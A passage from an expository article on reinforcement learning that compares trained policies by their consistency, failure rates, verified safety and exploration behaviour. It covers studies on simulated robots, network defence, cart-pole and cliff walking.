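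Two policies may also behave differently because one is simply worse. Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, propose a way to separate differences of preference from differences of ability. They run one policy until the other would choose a different action, then follow each policy separately for up to 10 steps. They count the disagreement as a matter of preference if it meets three conditions:

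- Both policies rate their own action well above the alternatives. The test converts each policy's action values into shares that add up to 1, and the average of the two largest shares must exceed 0.8.
- Both policies give the starting state a similar value, within 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.
- Each policy gives the state it ends up in a similar value, again within 0.1.

The test used a simulated car that merges into a lane beside another car. A cautious policy slowed down and merged behind, while policies with a larger reward for progress sped up and merged in front. With the largest progress reward, 927 of 2,756 disagreements counted as preferences. When both policies merged behind the other car, none of the 1,490 disagreements did. There were also no preferences when two policies had the same reward and amount of training, or when one had too little training to learn the task.

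The test uses each policy's own value estimates, so a poor policy that overestimates its return could pass. The result also depends on the chosen thresholds. When two actions are equally good, as north and east are on the mail-room robot's open floor, neither policy should assign its own choice a much higher value than the other action. The method would therefore discard the disagreement, even if the building's manager cares which way the robot goes.

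### Writing every criterion into the reward

One objection to all these methods is that any criterion that matters belongs in the reward. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton wrote in the 2021 paper that Vamplew and colleagues answer that a single reward signal can represent weighted objectives and attitudes to risk. For speed, the objection is often right. If designers know how much each extra step matters, they can express it as a step penalty, and the agent can then look for faster policies during training. A rule applied after training can only choose among the policies that training produced.

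*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) identifies exactly which preferences a Markov reward can express if the discount may vary from step to step. The preferences must rank every pair of prospects, contain no cycles and have no abrupt jumps. Adding the same experience before two prospects must scale the strength of the preference between them by a fixed factor between 0 and 1. Preferences must also satisfy independence, which means that a preference between two options still holds when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third.

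A limit on average failures violates independence. Suppose failures must not exceed 10%, a fast route takes 6 steps and fails 15% of the time, and a slow route takes 12 steps and never fails. The slow route is preferable because the fast one exceeds the limit. But if the robot must use the slow route on half its trips, the fast route is preferable for the other half, because the overall failure rate is then 7.5% and the average trip takes 9 steps.

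*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* proves that when there are several reward signals, a single Markov reward can rank all policies in the same order as the designer's rule only if that rule is a linear weighting of the signals, apart from trivial cases. A single reward therefore can't reproduce a rule that gives one criterion strict priority over another or sets a limit on one. It can still make any given deterministic policy optimal if that policy depends only on the current state. But the designer would need to know the right policy in advance. Training also often stops short of the optimum, so the ranking of the other policies matters too.

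**Criteria that depend on the whole distribution.** The same paper proves that no Markov reward can make the return match any of the standard risk-averse scores in every environment, at least for discount factors of 0.5 or more. Adding the running total of past rewards to the state, as described earlier, partly removes this obstacle, and Ávila Pires and colleagues show how to convert some goals of this kind into ordinary rewards on the larger state.

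The conversion doesn't cover every criterion. Bowling and colleagues say that a larger state repairs their example of a variance penalty, but a variance penalty can also violate independence. In the earlier example of deliveries on two floors, the policy that was at least as good on each floor scored worse when trips were split between the floors, and a larger state doesn't change that ranking.

Some preferences are settled only at deployment. The submarine's owner may learn about the restricted territory only after delivery, and a hospital may want more predictable arrival times than an office that uses the same robot. An agent that observes only the sum of its rewards has no record of the individual values. Vamplew and colleagues argue that an agent that receives separate rewards can learn about several possible trade-offs at once and adapt quickly when the user's priorities change.

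People may also have no fixed ranking. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a single reward can't represent goals that can't be compared. A manager who can't say how much extra speed would make up for a given loss of consistency may still be able to choose between Direct, Scout and Steady after watching them work.

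## Simulations: running the same trained policy many times

In a simulator, researchers can freeze a policy, run it thousands of times from the same start and switch on one source of noise at a time. With too few runs, they can miss rare failures. A policy that fails in 1% of episodes has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30 test episodes, a 92% chance in 256 and a more than 99.99% chance in 1,000. The main studies of consistency have used tests of these three sizes.

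### Early measures of reliability

In 2019, Chan and colleagues proposed seven measures of reliability. Two are the interquartile range and the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of a frozen policy's results across episodes. Another two apply the same statistics across training runs.

The other three follow a single training run over time. One measures how much the changes in score between successive evaluations vary, so steady improvement counts as stable. Another averages the largest drops from one evaluation to the next, and the last averages the largest falls below the run's previous best. Suppose a run climbs to 100 and then loses 5 points at each of the next eight evaluations. It never drops by more than 5 at once, but it ends 40 points below its peak.

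Chan and colleagues trained five algorithms on seven simulated control tasks, with 30 training runs of two million steps for each combination. They then froze the last policy from every run and tested it 30 times. Two of the algorithms, soft actor-critic (SAC) and TD3, learn the value of each action and adjust the policy towards high-valued ones. They had the best median scores in training but ranked relatively poorly on the two measures for frozen policies. SAC and TD3 had similar median scores in training, but SAC ranked higher on every measure of reliability during training.

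Four algorithms trained on 60 Atari video games gave a similar result. One of them, Rainbow, had a significantly higher median score than another, IQN, but IQN did better on many of the reliability measures.

These comparisons average each algorithm's rank across tasks, so they don't show how much more one algorithm varied than another. Thirty episodes is also a small sample for measuring rare failures, since the worst tenth is only three episodes.

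### Two robots and five kinds of noise

*Beyond Expected Return*, by Flageat, Lim and Cully, measures such differences in two simulated robots, the four-legged Ant and HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner that moves only in a vertical plane. It compares SAC and TD3 with two versions of evolution strategies (ES), a method that tries many randomly altered copies of a policy's parameters and moves towards those with the highest returns. The second version, R-ES, runs each copy 32 times and gives equal weight to a high average return and a low standard deviation.

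In the basic setting, the robot's start state varied at random. The other four settings added noise to its actions, its observations, its rewards or the policy's parameters. The noise was the same in training and testing. SAC normally picks its actions partly at random, but the researchers turned this randomness off for the tests.

They trained each method ten times in each setting and ran every final policy for 256 episodes of 1,000 steps. The published figures average the middle half of the ten training runs. The table gives the results for Ant when only the start state varied. MAD is again the median absolute deviation. The standard deviations are approximate because they are derived from an appendix that gives each method's average minus two standard deviations.

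| Method | Average return | Median return | MAD | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 7,269 | 7,437 | 1.70 | 773 |
| TD3 | 4,796 | 5,058 | 0.74 | 799 |
| ES | 5,306 | 5,312 | 0.31 | 52 |
| R-ES | 5,156 | 5,161 | 0.11 | 20 |

SAC's average return is 1,963 higher than ES's, and its MAD is 1.39 higher. The lower confidence bound is the average return minus α times the MAD. ES scores higher on it only if α is above 1,963/1.39, which means giving one unit of MAD more than about 1,400 times the weight of one unit of return. Few users would do that, so by this measure SAC is the better choice for almost everyone.

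The result is different when spread is measured by the standard deviation. The difference in spread is then about 721, so ES ranks higher when α is above 2.7, and a moderately cautious user might well choose ES.

The standard deviation and the MAD differ so much because SAC's bad episodes are rare and severe. Half of its episodes finish within about 2 points of the median, which would not happen with a standard deviation of 773 if returns varied smoothly. If a failed episode earned nothing, one failure in about 90 episodes would produce that standard deviation. Those failures would barely change the MAD, just as the door policy's failed deliveries did not show up in it.

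With noise in the actions, choosing the more consistent policy means giving up less average return. SAC averages 6,752 with a MAD of 119, and R-ES averages 4,790 with a MAD of 0.55. R-ES ranks above SAC once α exceeds about 17, or about 1.3 if the standard deviation is used instead of the MAD.

In the other settings on Ant, the methods' average returns differed more. With noisy observations, SAC and TD3 earned almost nothing on average, while both versions of ES averaged about 4,600 and varied far less, so ES was better on both measures. With noisy parameters, all four methods failed. R-ES's policies in this setting were the most consistent in the experiment, with a MAD of 0.00, but their average return was only 6.

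According to the paper's text, the two versions of ES were more consistent under every kind of noise, but the paper's numbers for HalfCheetah contradict this. The table gives the MAD in each setting.

| Noise | SAC | TD3 | ES | R-ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start state only | 150.9 | 100.3 | 154.1 | 100.3 |
| Actions | 210.0 | 139.4 | 182.3 | 134.0 |
| Observations | 279.7 | 229.9 | 192.7 | 126.6 |
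| Rewards | 206.9 | 141.1 | 184.3 | 129.4 |
| Policy parameters | 125.8 | 174.5 | 200.3 | 135.0 |

TD3 has a lower MAD than plain ES in four of the five settings, and a lower standard deviation in the same four. In three of those four, TD3's average return is also higher by about 900 points or more, so plain ES has a lower return there without being more consistent. SAC has the lowest MAD under parameter noise, but its average return there is −208.

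Two comparisons on HalfCheetah were also near-ties in average return. When only the start state varies, ES averages 2,457 and R-ES 2,450, but their standard deviations are about 705 and 207. The averages alone would give a user no reason to prefer R-ES. With noisy rewards, TD3 averages 3,217 and R-ES 3,200. R-ES is more consistent by MAD (129 against 141), but TD3 is more consistent by standard deviation (about 421 against 492).

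**Why evolution strategies might vary less.** The researchers suggest that evolution strategies (ES) favour policies that still work after small parameter changes, because ES judges each policy by the average return of slightly altered copies. They add that this may also keep ES away from less consistent policies with higher returns. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) supports the first suggestion. Across 13 tests on simple control and grid-world tasks, ES policies tolerated parameter changes 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as those tolerated by policies trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, depending on the measure of tolerance.

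That finding may not carry over to walking robots. In the parameter-noise test, plain ES beat SAC and TD3 on HalfCheetah, with an average of 1,562, but failed on Ant, as they did. Plain ES's returns also varied more than TD3's on HalfCheetah, so tolerance of parameter changes does not always produce consistent returns.

R-ES, which trains for consistency, matched or beat the average return of plain ES in eight of the ten settings. Where it did better, part of the gain may come from averaging 32 runs of each copy rather than from the penalty on spread.

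### Measuring spread in behaviour

A robot can earn the same return every time while moving differently each time. *Beyond Expected Return* gives the example of a kitchen robot that varies its path at random, which makes it harder for a person to work around. To measure this, the researchers recorded the share of time each foot touched the ground in every episode, which gives four numbers for Ant and two for HalfCheetah. They then calculated the distance between every pair of episodes and took the MAD of those distances:

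behavioural MAD = median(|D − median(D)|)

where D is the list of distances.

On Ant, the methods ranked much as they did for return. R-ES did well on both robots, although its training rewarded only consistent returns. Plain ES was much less consistent on HalfCheetah. When the researchers also compared the full sequence of states in each episode, both versions of ES lost much of their advantage.

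The formula can miss inconsistent behaviour because it measures how much the distances vary rather than how large they are. Suppose a delivery robot takes the left corridor in 156 of 256 runs and the right corridor in the other 100, and all runs through the same corridor are identical. More than half of all pairs of runs used the same corridor, so the median distance and the behavioural MAD are both 0. The robot would score as perfectly consistent, although nobody could reliably predict which corridor it would take. The average distance between pairs would be above 0 and would show the inconsistency.

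### The effect of one more training update

In the tests so far, the policy stayed fixed while the episodes varied. A policy that is still learning can also change abruptly from one update to the next. *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood* (Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) found that, for popular algorithms, a single update to a policy can lead to a wide range of returns, depending on which data the update happens to use.

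In *Moments Matter*, Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) tried to reduce this spread. They modified PPO, which trains a second network, the critic, to predict returns and favours actions that turn out better than predicted. They replaced the critic with one that predicts the whole distribution of returns. During training, one version penalised the distribution's kurtosis, a measure of how often extreme outcomes occur, and another penalised its skewness, a measure of how lopsided it is.

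They trained each version ten times on four simulated robots. To measure stability, they took a trained policy, updated it separately with many different small batches of data, and calculated the standard deviation of the resulting returns. The last column shows the correlation between the ordinary critic's predictions and the actual returns after such updates.

| Robot | Ordinary PPO | Kurtosis penalty | Skewness penalty | Critic's correlation with returns |
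|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 77 | 98 | 0.49 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 413 | 288 | 0.74 |
| Hopper | 234 | 58 | 142 | 0.50 |
| Walker2D | 799 | 196 | 227 | 0.20 |

The kurtosis penalty cut the spread by 75% on Walker2D but widened it by 56% on HalfCheetah, while average returns stayed comparable. Without a penalty, predicting the whole distribution raised the spread on Walker2D to 1,246. Jabs and colleagues argue that the penalties help when the critic predicts returns poorly, which fits the results on Walker2D and HalfCheetah. But four robots are too few to settle whether this explanation is right, and the critic's correlation was almost the same on Ant and Hopper even though the spread fell by 27% on one and 75% on the other.

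As written, the skewness penalty counts against a long tail of good outcomes and rewards a long tail of bad ones, although its stated aim is to discourage skew in either direction.

This kind of stability matters only if the robot will be trained further after delivery, because two policies with the same return today may respond very differently to the next update.

It also affects which policy a developer should freeze. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues, 2026) examines the two usual choices, the last policy of a training run and the best of those tested at intervals. On standard control tasks, both could fall well short of the best policy that appeared during the run. The paper recommends using a separate set of test episodes to choose the policy, within a fixed computing budget. Chan and colleagues froze the last policy of each run, so their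 results for frozen policies depend partly on when training happened to stop.

### Two ways to defend a network

In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) applied several of Chan and colleagues' measures to agents that defend simulated computer networks. They trained 25 agents for each reward function and ran each final policy for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

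MiniCAGE, one of the simulators Bates and colleagues used, represents a company network with 13 computers. An attacker enters through the users' machines and tries to move through the enterprise machines to an operational server. The standard reward is a detailed list of penalties, including 1 point for restoring a machine and 10 for an attack that disrupts the operational server. The researchers compared it with simpler rewards. One of these gives 1 point for each step on which no machine is compromised and the attacker remains among the users' machines, and subtracts 1 point when the server is disrupted.

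When they scored both sets of agents with the standard reward, the averages were almost equal.

| Measure | Simple reward | Standard reward |
|---|---|---|
| Average score per step | −1.01 | −0.99 |
| Median score per step | −0.96 | −1.09 |
| Compromised machines per step | 1.35 | 1.41 |
| Compromised machines per step, worst 5% | 2.93 | 2.02 |
| Server disruptions per episode | 2.56 | 0.03 |
| Attacker's privileged access to enterprise machines, count per episode | 2.72 | 21.80 |

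Agents trained with the simple reward usually kept the attacker among the users' machines, which gave them the better median. When they failed, the attacker compromised more machines and disrupted the server more often. Agents trained with the standard reward protected the server but let the attacker spend much longer on the enterprise machines next to it. Bates and colleagues consider this strategy untenable in a real network, and suggest that further tuning might fix the failures of the simple-reward agents. An operator who can't tolerate a single disruption might still prefer the standard-reward agents.

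The comparison is weakened because the paper describes its worst-5% figure in one place as the worst episodes of a fixed policy and in another as the worst policies. If the figure refers to episodes, every agent trained with the simple reward would carry some risk, but if it refers to policies, a buyer could avoid most of that risk by testing the 25 agents and rejecting the bad ones.

The disruption counts also fit poorly with the scores. Bates and colleagues attribute the gap between average and median scores to the large penalty for disruptions, so agents with fewer disruptions should have better average scores. But a third group of agents, trained with a reward that omitted this penalty, had only 0.28 disruptions per episode and a worse average score of −1.37.

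In their other simulator, Yawning Titan, a defender can earn a perfect return even though machines are regularly compromised. The attacker moves first on each step and attacks 90% of the time, always successfully. The defender then restores the machine before the simulator calculates the reward. Agents trained to keep every machine clean earned 100 points out of 100, although the attacker had compromised an average of 0.9 machines per step. Bates and colleagues therefore also count machines that the attacker compromises partway through a step.

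The order of moves made a large difference to the number of compromised machines, though a real attacker doesn't take turns. In networks of 2 to 50 machines, agents trained with the simple reward had an average of 0.90 compromised machines when the attacker always moved first, and 4.50 when the order was random in both training and testing.

### Failures from 12 starts in 100 million

Cart-pole is a standard test in which a policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The policy earns 1 point per step, up to 500, until the pole leans more than 12 degrees or the cart leaves its track. The reward therefore covers the whole safety requirement, so a designer might expect a policy with a near-perfect average to be safe.

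In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) checked six such policies. Each was a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rotation speed. All six averaged at least 490 points over 30 episodes.

König and colleagues used a verifier that follows all the possible start states at once, instead of running more episodes. It treats the start states as a four-dimensional box and cuts it into pieces within which the policy always takes the same action. It then calculates a new box that contains every state each piece could lead to, and repeats the process at the next step. If no box crosses the safety limits in 200 steps, the verifier has proven the policy safe for that long.

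The verifier could not prove any of the six policies safe for 200 steps, and it proved one of them safe for only 27. This doesn't show that all six are unsafe. The calculated boxes are slightly too large, and the excess builds up, so a box can cross a limit that no real episode would reach. A figure such as 27 may therefore reflect the verifier's imprecision as much as the policy's behavior. In a separate check on 18 policies, König and colleagues split the start region that led to the first apparent violation into 16 smaller boxes. In 16 of 21 cases, every smaller box remained safe beyond the step where the original one had failed.

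For two of the six policies, however, they found actual episodes that failed before step 200. One of these policies failed from only 12 of 100 million random start states. A test of 1,000 episodes has about a 0.01% chance of including such a start, and a tester would need about 25 million episodes for a 95% chance. Whether that failure rate matters depends on how often people use the policy. A thousand machines that each ran it 10,000 times a year would together have about one failure a year.

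König and colleagues also used the verifier's results for training. They traced each apparent violation back 10 steps and started half of the new training episodes from there. In a larger set of runs, this raised the average number of steps proven safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7. Ordinary extra training raised it to at least 85.2. The average return fell from 496 to 423 with the targeted training and to 477 with ordinary training, perhaps because the new training episodes ended at step 200 while the test covered 500 steps.

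In their second task, a car in a valley has to build up speed by rolling back and forth and must reach the top of a hill within 200 steps. The original policies had an average return of 84, but the verifier could prove that they met the deadline from only 55.7% of the start region. Most of the missing proofs reflected real failures. When König and colleagues divided the start region into small parts in a separate check, 98.6% of the parts without a proof contained an actual episode that missed the deadline. With targeted training, 53 of 60 runs produced a policy that provably met the deadline from every start, compared with 46 of 60 with ordinary extra training. Average return rose to 92 in both groups.

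### Noise that nobody modelled

Such a proof applies only to the simulated cart, whose exact equations the verifier uses. A real cart might have a sticky wheel or a slow sensor. Running more episodes doesn't correct for differences between the simulation and reality either. Suppose a designer simulates the office building with a door that staff lock 15% of the time, when they actually lock it 25% of the time. A million simulated trips would give the door policy an average return very close to 8.5, but its real average would be 7.5.

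The same limit applies to measures of spread. *Beyond Expected Return* used the same noise in training and testing, so its results don't show which policy would remain consistent under a kind of noise missing from training.

Even when the simulator is accurate, the test has to match the way people will use the policy. *BlinkMimic* (2026) describes a method for training a simulated humanoid to copy recorded movements. After the average return reaches its target, the humanoid still fails at a few points in a few recordings. Failures during training don't reliably show where these points are, because the training policy has extra noise and differs from the policy people will use. The method therefore uses a second simulator to repeatedly test the policy, in the form people will use, on the whole library of movements. It then directs part of the later training to the moments just before a failure.

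Some researchers now use learned simulators, which replace the physics equations with a neural network that predicts what will happen next. Such a network may have little information about failures. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, examined a published system for a four-legged robot and found that the recording released with it contained no falls. In a simulated run, the robot counts as having fallen only if part of the network predicts a fall. Singh made 18 modified copies of the network, all of which predicted the robot's motion more accurately than the original, both one and eight steps ahead. But 13 of them produced policies that failed in a conventional physics simulator.

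A learned simulator can also get the overall success rate roughly right but the kinds of failure wrong. *WorldFailBench* (2026) compares seven such simulators with reference runs of the same robot policies. On average, their estimates of how often a policy made planning or execution errors were off by 15.9 to 33.5 percentage points. A designer choosing between two policies with equal success rates would need to know how each one fails, because picking up the wrong object may cause very different harm from dropping the right one.

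Researchers can correct a simulator's average by running some of the same trials in reality. Suppose a policy succeeds in 45 of 50 simulated trials and in 40 of 50 matching real ones. The simulator then overestimates the success rate by about 10 percentage points, so a rate of 92% over 10,000 simulated trials suggests a real rate of about 82%. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) develops a method of this kind that gives valid statistical guarantees from a large simulation and a smaller number of real trials. The correction's accuracy depends on the paired trials, and 50 of them would probably not include a failure that happens once in 1,000 runs.

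## Simulations: what continued exploration does after learning

In a simulator, researchers can also switch an agent's own randomness on or off, separately for training and for evaluation. Changing the evaluation setting can reverse the ranking of two policies. Randomness during training can also change how a policy behaves once that randomness is off.

### Walking along a cliff

Cliff walking is a gridworld from *Q-learning*, a section of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. The grid has 4 rows and 12 columns. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner and must reach the bottom-right corner, and the ten squares between them are a cliff. Each ordinary step gives a reward of −1, while a step into the cliff gives −100 and puts the agent back at the start. There is no discount.

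The shortest path runs along the edge of the cliff and takes 13 steps, for a return of −13. The path furthest from the cliff runs along the top row and takes 17 steps, for a return of −17. An agent that never moves at random should therefore take the edge path.

During training, however, the agent picks a random direction on 10% of its steps. All four directions are equally likely, so on each of the ten squares above the cliff it has a 2.5% chance of stepping off. Its chance of falling during a crossing is therefore 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. Each fall loses 100 points, so falls lower the return by an average of about 22 points per crossing, while the shorter path raises it by only 4.

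Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, respond differently to this risk. Both keep an estimate Q(s,a) of the return from taking action a in state s, and after every step they move that estimate towards a target:

Q-learning: reward + highest Q(s′,a) over all actions a

Sarsa: reward + Q(s′,a′)

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the agent actually takes there, which is sometimes a random one.

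Suppose the agent is on the edge, six steps from the goal. If it acts perfectly afterwards, going right gives a return of −6 and going up or left gives −8. Stepping off the cliff gives −113, because the agent loses 100 points and then needs 13 more steps. Q-learning values the square at −6, since it assumes the best action. Averaging over the random moves instead gives

0.925 × (−6) + 0.025 × (−8 − 8 − 113) ≈ −8.8

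Sarsa's targets include this average at every square along the edge, so its estimates there drop until a path higher up the grid looks better.

When 10% of moves are random, Q-learning keeps falling off the cliff and earns less per episode than Sarsa, even though it has learned the values of the optimal path. With exploration switched off, Q-learning earns more, because its agent follows the edge for a return of −13 while Sarsa's agent takes a longer path. Sutton and Barto add that if the exploration rate falls gradually during training, both algorithms end up on the optimal path.

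By a rough calculation, the 13-step edge path and the 17-step path have the same expected return when about 1.5% of moves are random, a rate between these two settings. At that rate, the edge path earns about 4 points more on most trips but loses more than 100 points on about 4% of them.

### Learning with the random moves in mind

Sarsa's caution comes from the way it updates its estimates. *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited* (Shani, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) makes that caution an explicit objective by looking for the best policy for an agent that always moves at random on a fixed share ε of its steps.

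To find it, they treat the random moves as part of the environment, as if the floor were slippery. The reward for choosing action a becomes

(1 − ε) × reward of a + ε × average reward of a random move

and the transition probabilities change in the same way. Any standard method can then solve the modified problem. One of their algorithms simply records the action the agent chose, rather than the random one that replaced it, and treats the result as the environment's doing.

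They prove that a policy that is optimal for one exploration rate never does worse at a lower rate. A designer can therefore train with random moves and remove them afterwards without reducing the return. But a policy learned this way isn't necessarily optimal once the random moves are removed. An agent that had learned the 17-step path would earn −17 without exploration, which is better than before but still 4 points worse than the edge path.

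The guarantee fails for continuous actions, such as motor torques, when the agent explores by adding Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise to its chosen action. For example, if two good torques lie on either side of a bad one, the best centre for wide noise can be the bad torque. Without the noise, the agent would then apply the bad torque every time.

Planning for random moves has a cost and a benefit, which Shani and colleagues combine in one bound. Let L be the largest loss from making one random move and then acting optimally, and let δ be the error in the agent's value estimates. The agent's loss compared with the optimal policy is at most

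εL/(1 − γ) + 2(1 − ε)γδ/(1 − γ)

The first term grows with the exploration rate and is large near a cliff, where one random move can be disastrous. The second term shrinks as the exploration rate rises, because the more often an agent moves at random, the less it relies on its faulty estimates.

In a modified cliff task, the agent has to cross a narrow passage to reach the goal, and 30% of its moves are random. With that much exploration, the best policy is to stay on the near side and collect a tiny reward. Cutting the rate of random moves to 10% in and around the passage improved results, but it required knowing in advance where the danger was.

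They also tested neural networks on five Atari games in which one wrong action can end the episode. The agents made 1% of moves at random in training and 0.1% in evaluation. Compared with a standard algorithm, the version that records the chosen action raised the average test score from 1,720 to 2,686 on Frostbite and from 9,049 to 12,846 on Riverraid, but lowered it from 402 to 392 on Breakout. On six continuous control tasks, the agents had noise in training but not in evaluation. The same change raised the test return from 2,729 to 4,579 on HalfCheetah, but lowered it slightly on Hopper, from 3,099 to 3,037.

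### Rewarding randomness near a hazard

A bonus for randomness can also keep an agent away from a cliff, even if the agent can't fall off. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) show this with a fenced cliff. The agent has four possible moves from a square in the open but only three from a square next to the fence, so the highest possible entropy is log₂ 4 = 2 bits in the open and log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits beside the fence.

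An agent that earns an entropy bonus at every step earns less of it when it walks along the fence. This lowers the value of squares along the fence and of squares that tend to lead there, though the effect weakens with distance. At higher temperatures, which give the bonus more weight, the agent's most likely path runs further from the cliff and takes longer to reach the goal.

The same reasoning applies to any hazard. The researchers call an action viable if, after taking it, the agent can still avoid failure forever. A safe policy can randomise only among viable actions, so the bonus steers it towards states with more viable actions.

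Massiani and colleagues prove three results for problems with finitely many states and actions and no chance in the environment:

- As the temperature rises, the total entropy of the best safe policy never falls, and the policy approaches the one that maximises entropy alone.
- If a penalty for failure replaces the fence, a large enough penalty pushes the probability of every unsafe action below any chosen limit. No finite penalty brings it to zero.
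- Above some finite penalty, an agent that always takes the policy's most likely action is completely safe.

They did not prove that such an agent can withstand disturbances, but they tested it by training agents with SAC, which rewards entropy, at several temperatures. In evaluation, they used only the policy's most likely action, to remove its own randomness, and then added outside noise that was absent from training. They ran 100 episodes for each temperature and measured how often the agent avoided failure.

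In one task, an agent balanced a pendulum and was rewarded for leaning it towards 40 degrees, an angle its motor was too weak to hold. Leaning past 90 degrees counted as failure. Agents trained at higher temperatures kept the pendulum closer to upright and coped with much stronger noise. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, higher temperatures also made the agents more resistant to noise but slowed their gait. Some agents learned to stand still and collect the reward for staying upright.

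The penalty for failure has to grow with the temperature, because a high enough temperature outweighs any fixed penalty and makes the policy less safe. Very high temperatures can also stop the agent from finishing the task if every route to the goal is risky. Massiani and colleagues still advise against routinely lowering the temperature towards zero when resistance to disturbances matters.

The number of safe actions is also only a rough guide to safety. A state with 20 actions, 10 of them fatal, allows up to 3.3 bits of entropy among the safe ones, while a state with four actions, all safe, allows at most 2 bits. The bonus favours the first state, even though a random action taken by mistake there is fatal half the time.

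### When the bonus favours a hopeless state

The argument about viable actions relies on a large penalty for failure. Without one, an agent may prefer a state in which its actions make no difference, because it can act completely at random there and collect the full bonus. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives an example in which the agent's action is a number between −1 and 1. The agent first chooses between two states. In the good state, actions between −0.1 and 0.1 earn 1 and all others lose 20. In the bad state, every action loses 1.

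For a continuous action chosen evenly from some range, the entropy is the logarithm of the range's width, which is negative for a width below 1. In the good state, the agent has to stay within a range of width 0.2, so its entropy is log 0.2 = −1.61 in natural logarithms. In the bad state, it can use the whole range, for an entropy of log 2 = 0.69. With a temperature of 1, and ignoring the slight discount, the two states are worth

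good state: 1 − 1.61 = −0.61

bad state: −1 + 0.69 = −0.31

SAC therefore learned to head for the bad state. PPO, which represented methods that don't include entropy in a state's value, learned to choose the good one. By the same calculation, the good state has the higher value at any temperature below about 0.87. If the range of successful actions were ten times narrower, the temperature would have to be below about 0.43, so the entropy bonus has to be smaller in tasks that need more precision.

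Zhang and colleagues prove that someone could add traps like this to any problem with continuous actions. The policy that maximises reward plus entropy would then be as bad as the worst policy in the original problem, while the policy with the highest ordinary return would stay the same. More training wouldn't help, because the theorem describes the result of perfect training. The theorem doesn't show how common such traps are.

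Their experiments suggest that some realistic tasks contain them. They compared SAC and PPO over five training runs each, with the entropy bonus applied during training. SAC did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle or flying a quadrotor (a four-rotor drone) along a path, and at controlling a four-legged robot. It did better at balancing a two-link arm, getting around a wall and hopping.

In the vehicle task, they examined a moment when the car was about to leave its path and only a small range of actions would bring it back. The entropy bonus available further off the path made those actions look worse than they were. When the researchers changed SAC to ignore the bonus wherever it distorted the action values too much, the car steered and braked back onto the path. The change also improved SAC on the quadrotor. They don't propose it as a practical method, because it requires reliably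 comparing the action values with and without the bonus in every state.

### Two ways to train a quadcopter

SAC did much better in another drone simulation. *Dynamic Entropy Tuning in Reinforcement Learning Low-Level Quadcopter Control* (Mahran, Gamal and El-Badawy, 2024) compared it with TD3, which learns a deterministic policy and explores by adding noise to its actions. Both agents set the speeds of the four rotors directly and had to keep the drone hovering at a fixed point. Their actions included randomness during training but were deterministic during evaluation.

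The agents first trained from starting positions within half a metre of the target in each direction. Both then stabilised from the corner of that region. The TD3 agent crashed almost immediately when it started 0.8 metres away along each horizontal axis. The SAC agent stabilised even when it started well outside that region, 1.5 metres away along each horizontal axis and 1 metre above the target.

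In a second experiment, the training region extended 2.5 metres along each horizontal axis. The two agents performed almost identically from a starting point closer to the target, but from the far corner of the region, TD3 crashed and SAC stabilised. SAC also recovered from a point outside the region, 3.5 metres from the target along each horizontal axis and 2 metres above it.

The agents weren't tied on training reward: in the small region, TD3's average reached about 175,000 and SAC's about 2,750,000. However, the reward includes a term of 1/(7 × distance from the target), which grows without limit as the drone gets closer. If these figures are totals for a 502-step episode, they correspond to TD3 hovering about 0.4 millimetres from the target and SAC about 0.03, a difference that hardly matters in flight. The crashes are better evidence that SAC had learned something more useful.

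Mahran and colleagues also varied the kind of randomness in the larger region. TD3's reward peaked and then declined as training continued, and the decline was worse with more outside noise. SAC with a fixed temperature reached a relatively low reward. SAC with an automatically adjusted temperature did best and stayed stable, but with added outside noise its reward also declined after peaking.

They conclude that automatic adjustment prevents this forgetting. The evidence is thin, because they report no repeat runs with different seeds, and SAC and TD3 differ in more than their randomness. Zhang and colleagues trained a quadrotor on a different task, following a path, and compared SAC with PPO, which also acts randomly during training. Together, the studies don't support a general preference for stochastic or deterministic training of drones.

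### How randomness can make training runs more alike

Separately trained policies often behave differently even when their returns are similar. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, QED, that uses added randomness to make the policies more alike. QED raises the temperature in states where the agent's value estimates are unreliable.

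Suppose two training runs produce slightly different value estimates at the same junction. In the first, left has an estimated value of 10 and right has 9, while in the second these values are swapped. At a temperature of 0.1, the first policy goes left more than 99.9% of the time and the second goes right just as often, so a small error produces opposite behaviour. At a temperature of 2, the first goes left on 62% of trips and the second on 38%, so the policies are more alike because both are closer to choosing evenly.

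The theorem behind QED bounds the difference between the two runs' policies in a state. Let D be the largest difference between the runs' estimates for any action in that state, and choose a number κ (kappa). If both runs use a temperature of at least D/κ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their policies in that state is at most 2κ.

The proof compares the probabilities that the two policies assign to an action. The logarithm of their ratio is the sum of two parts, each at most κ. The first is the difference between the two value estimates divided by the temperature, and the second comes from the factors that make each policy's probabilities add up to 1. In the example, D is 1 and a temperature of 2 gives κ = 0.5, so the bound of 2κ is 1. The actual divergence is about 0.12, compared with about 10 at a temperature of 0.1.

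A second theorem shows that the extra randomness need not last. If both runs share these temperatures, their disagreement shrinks by at least the discount factor with every round of updates. The temperature then falls towards its minimum, and the value estimates approach the optimal ones to within an error that depends on that minimum.

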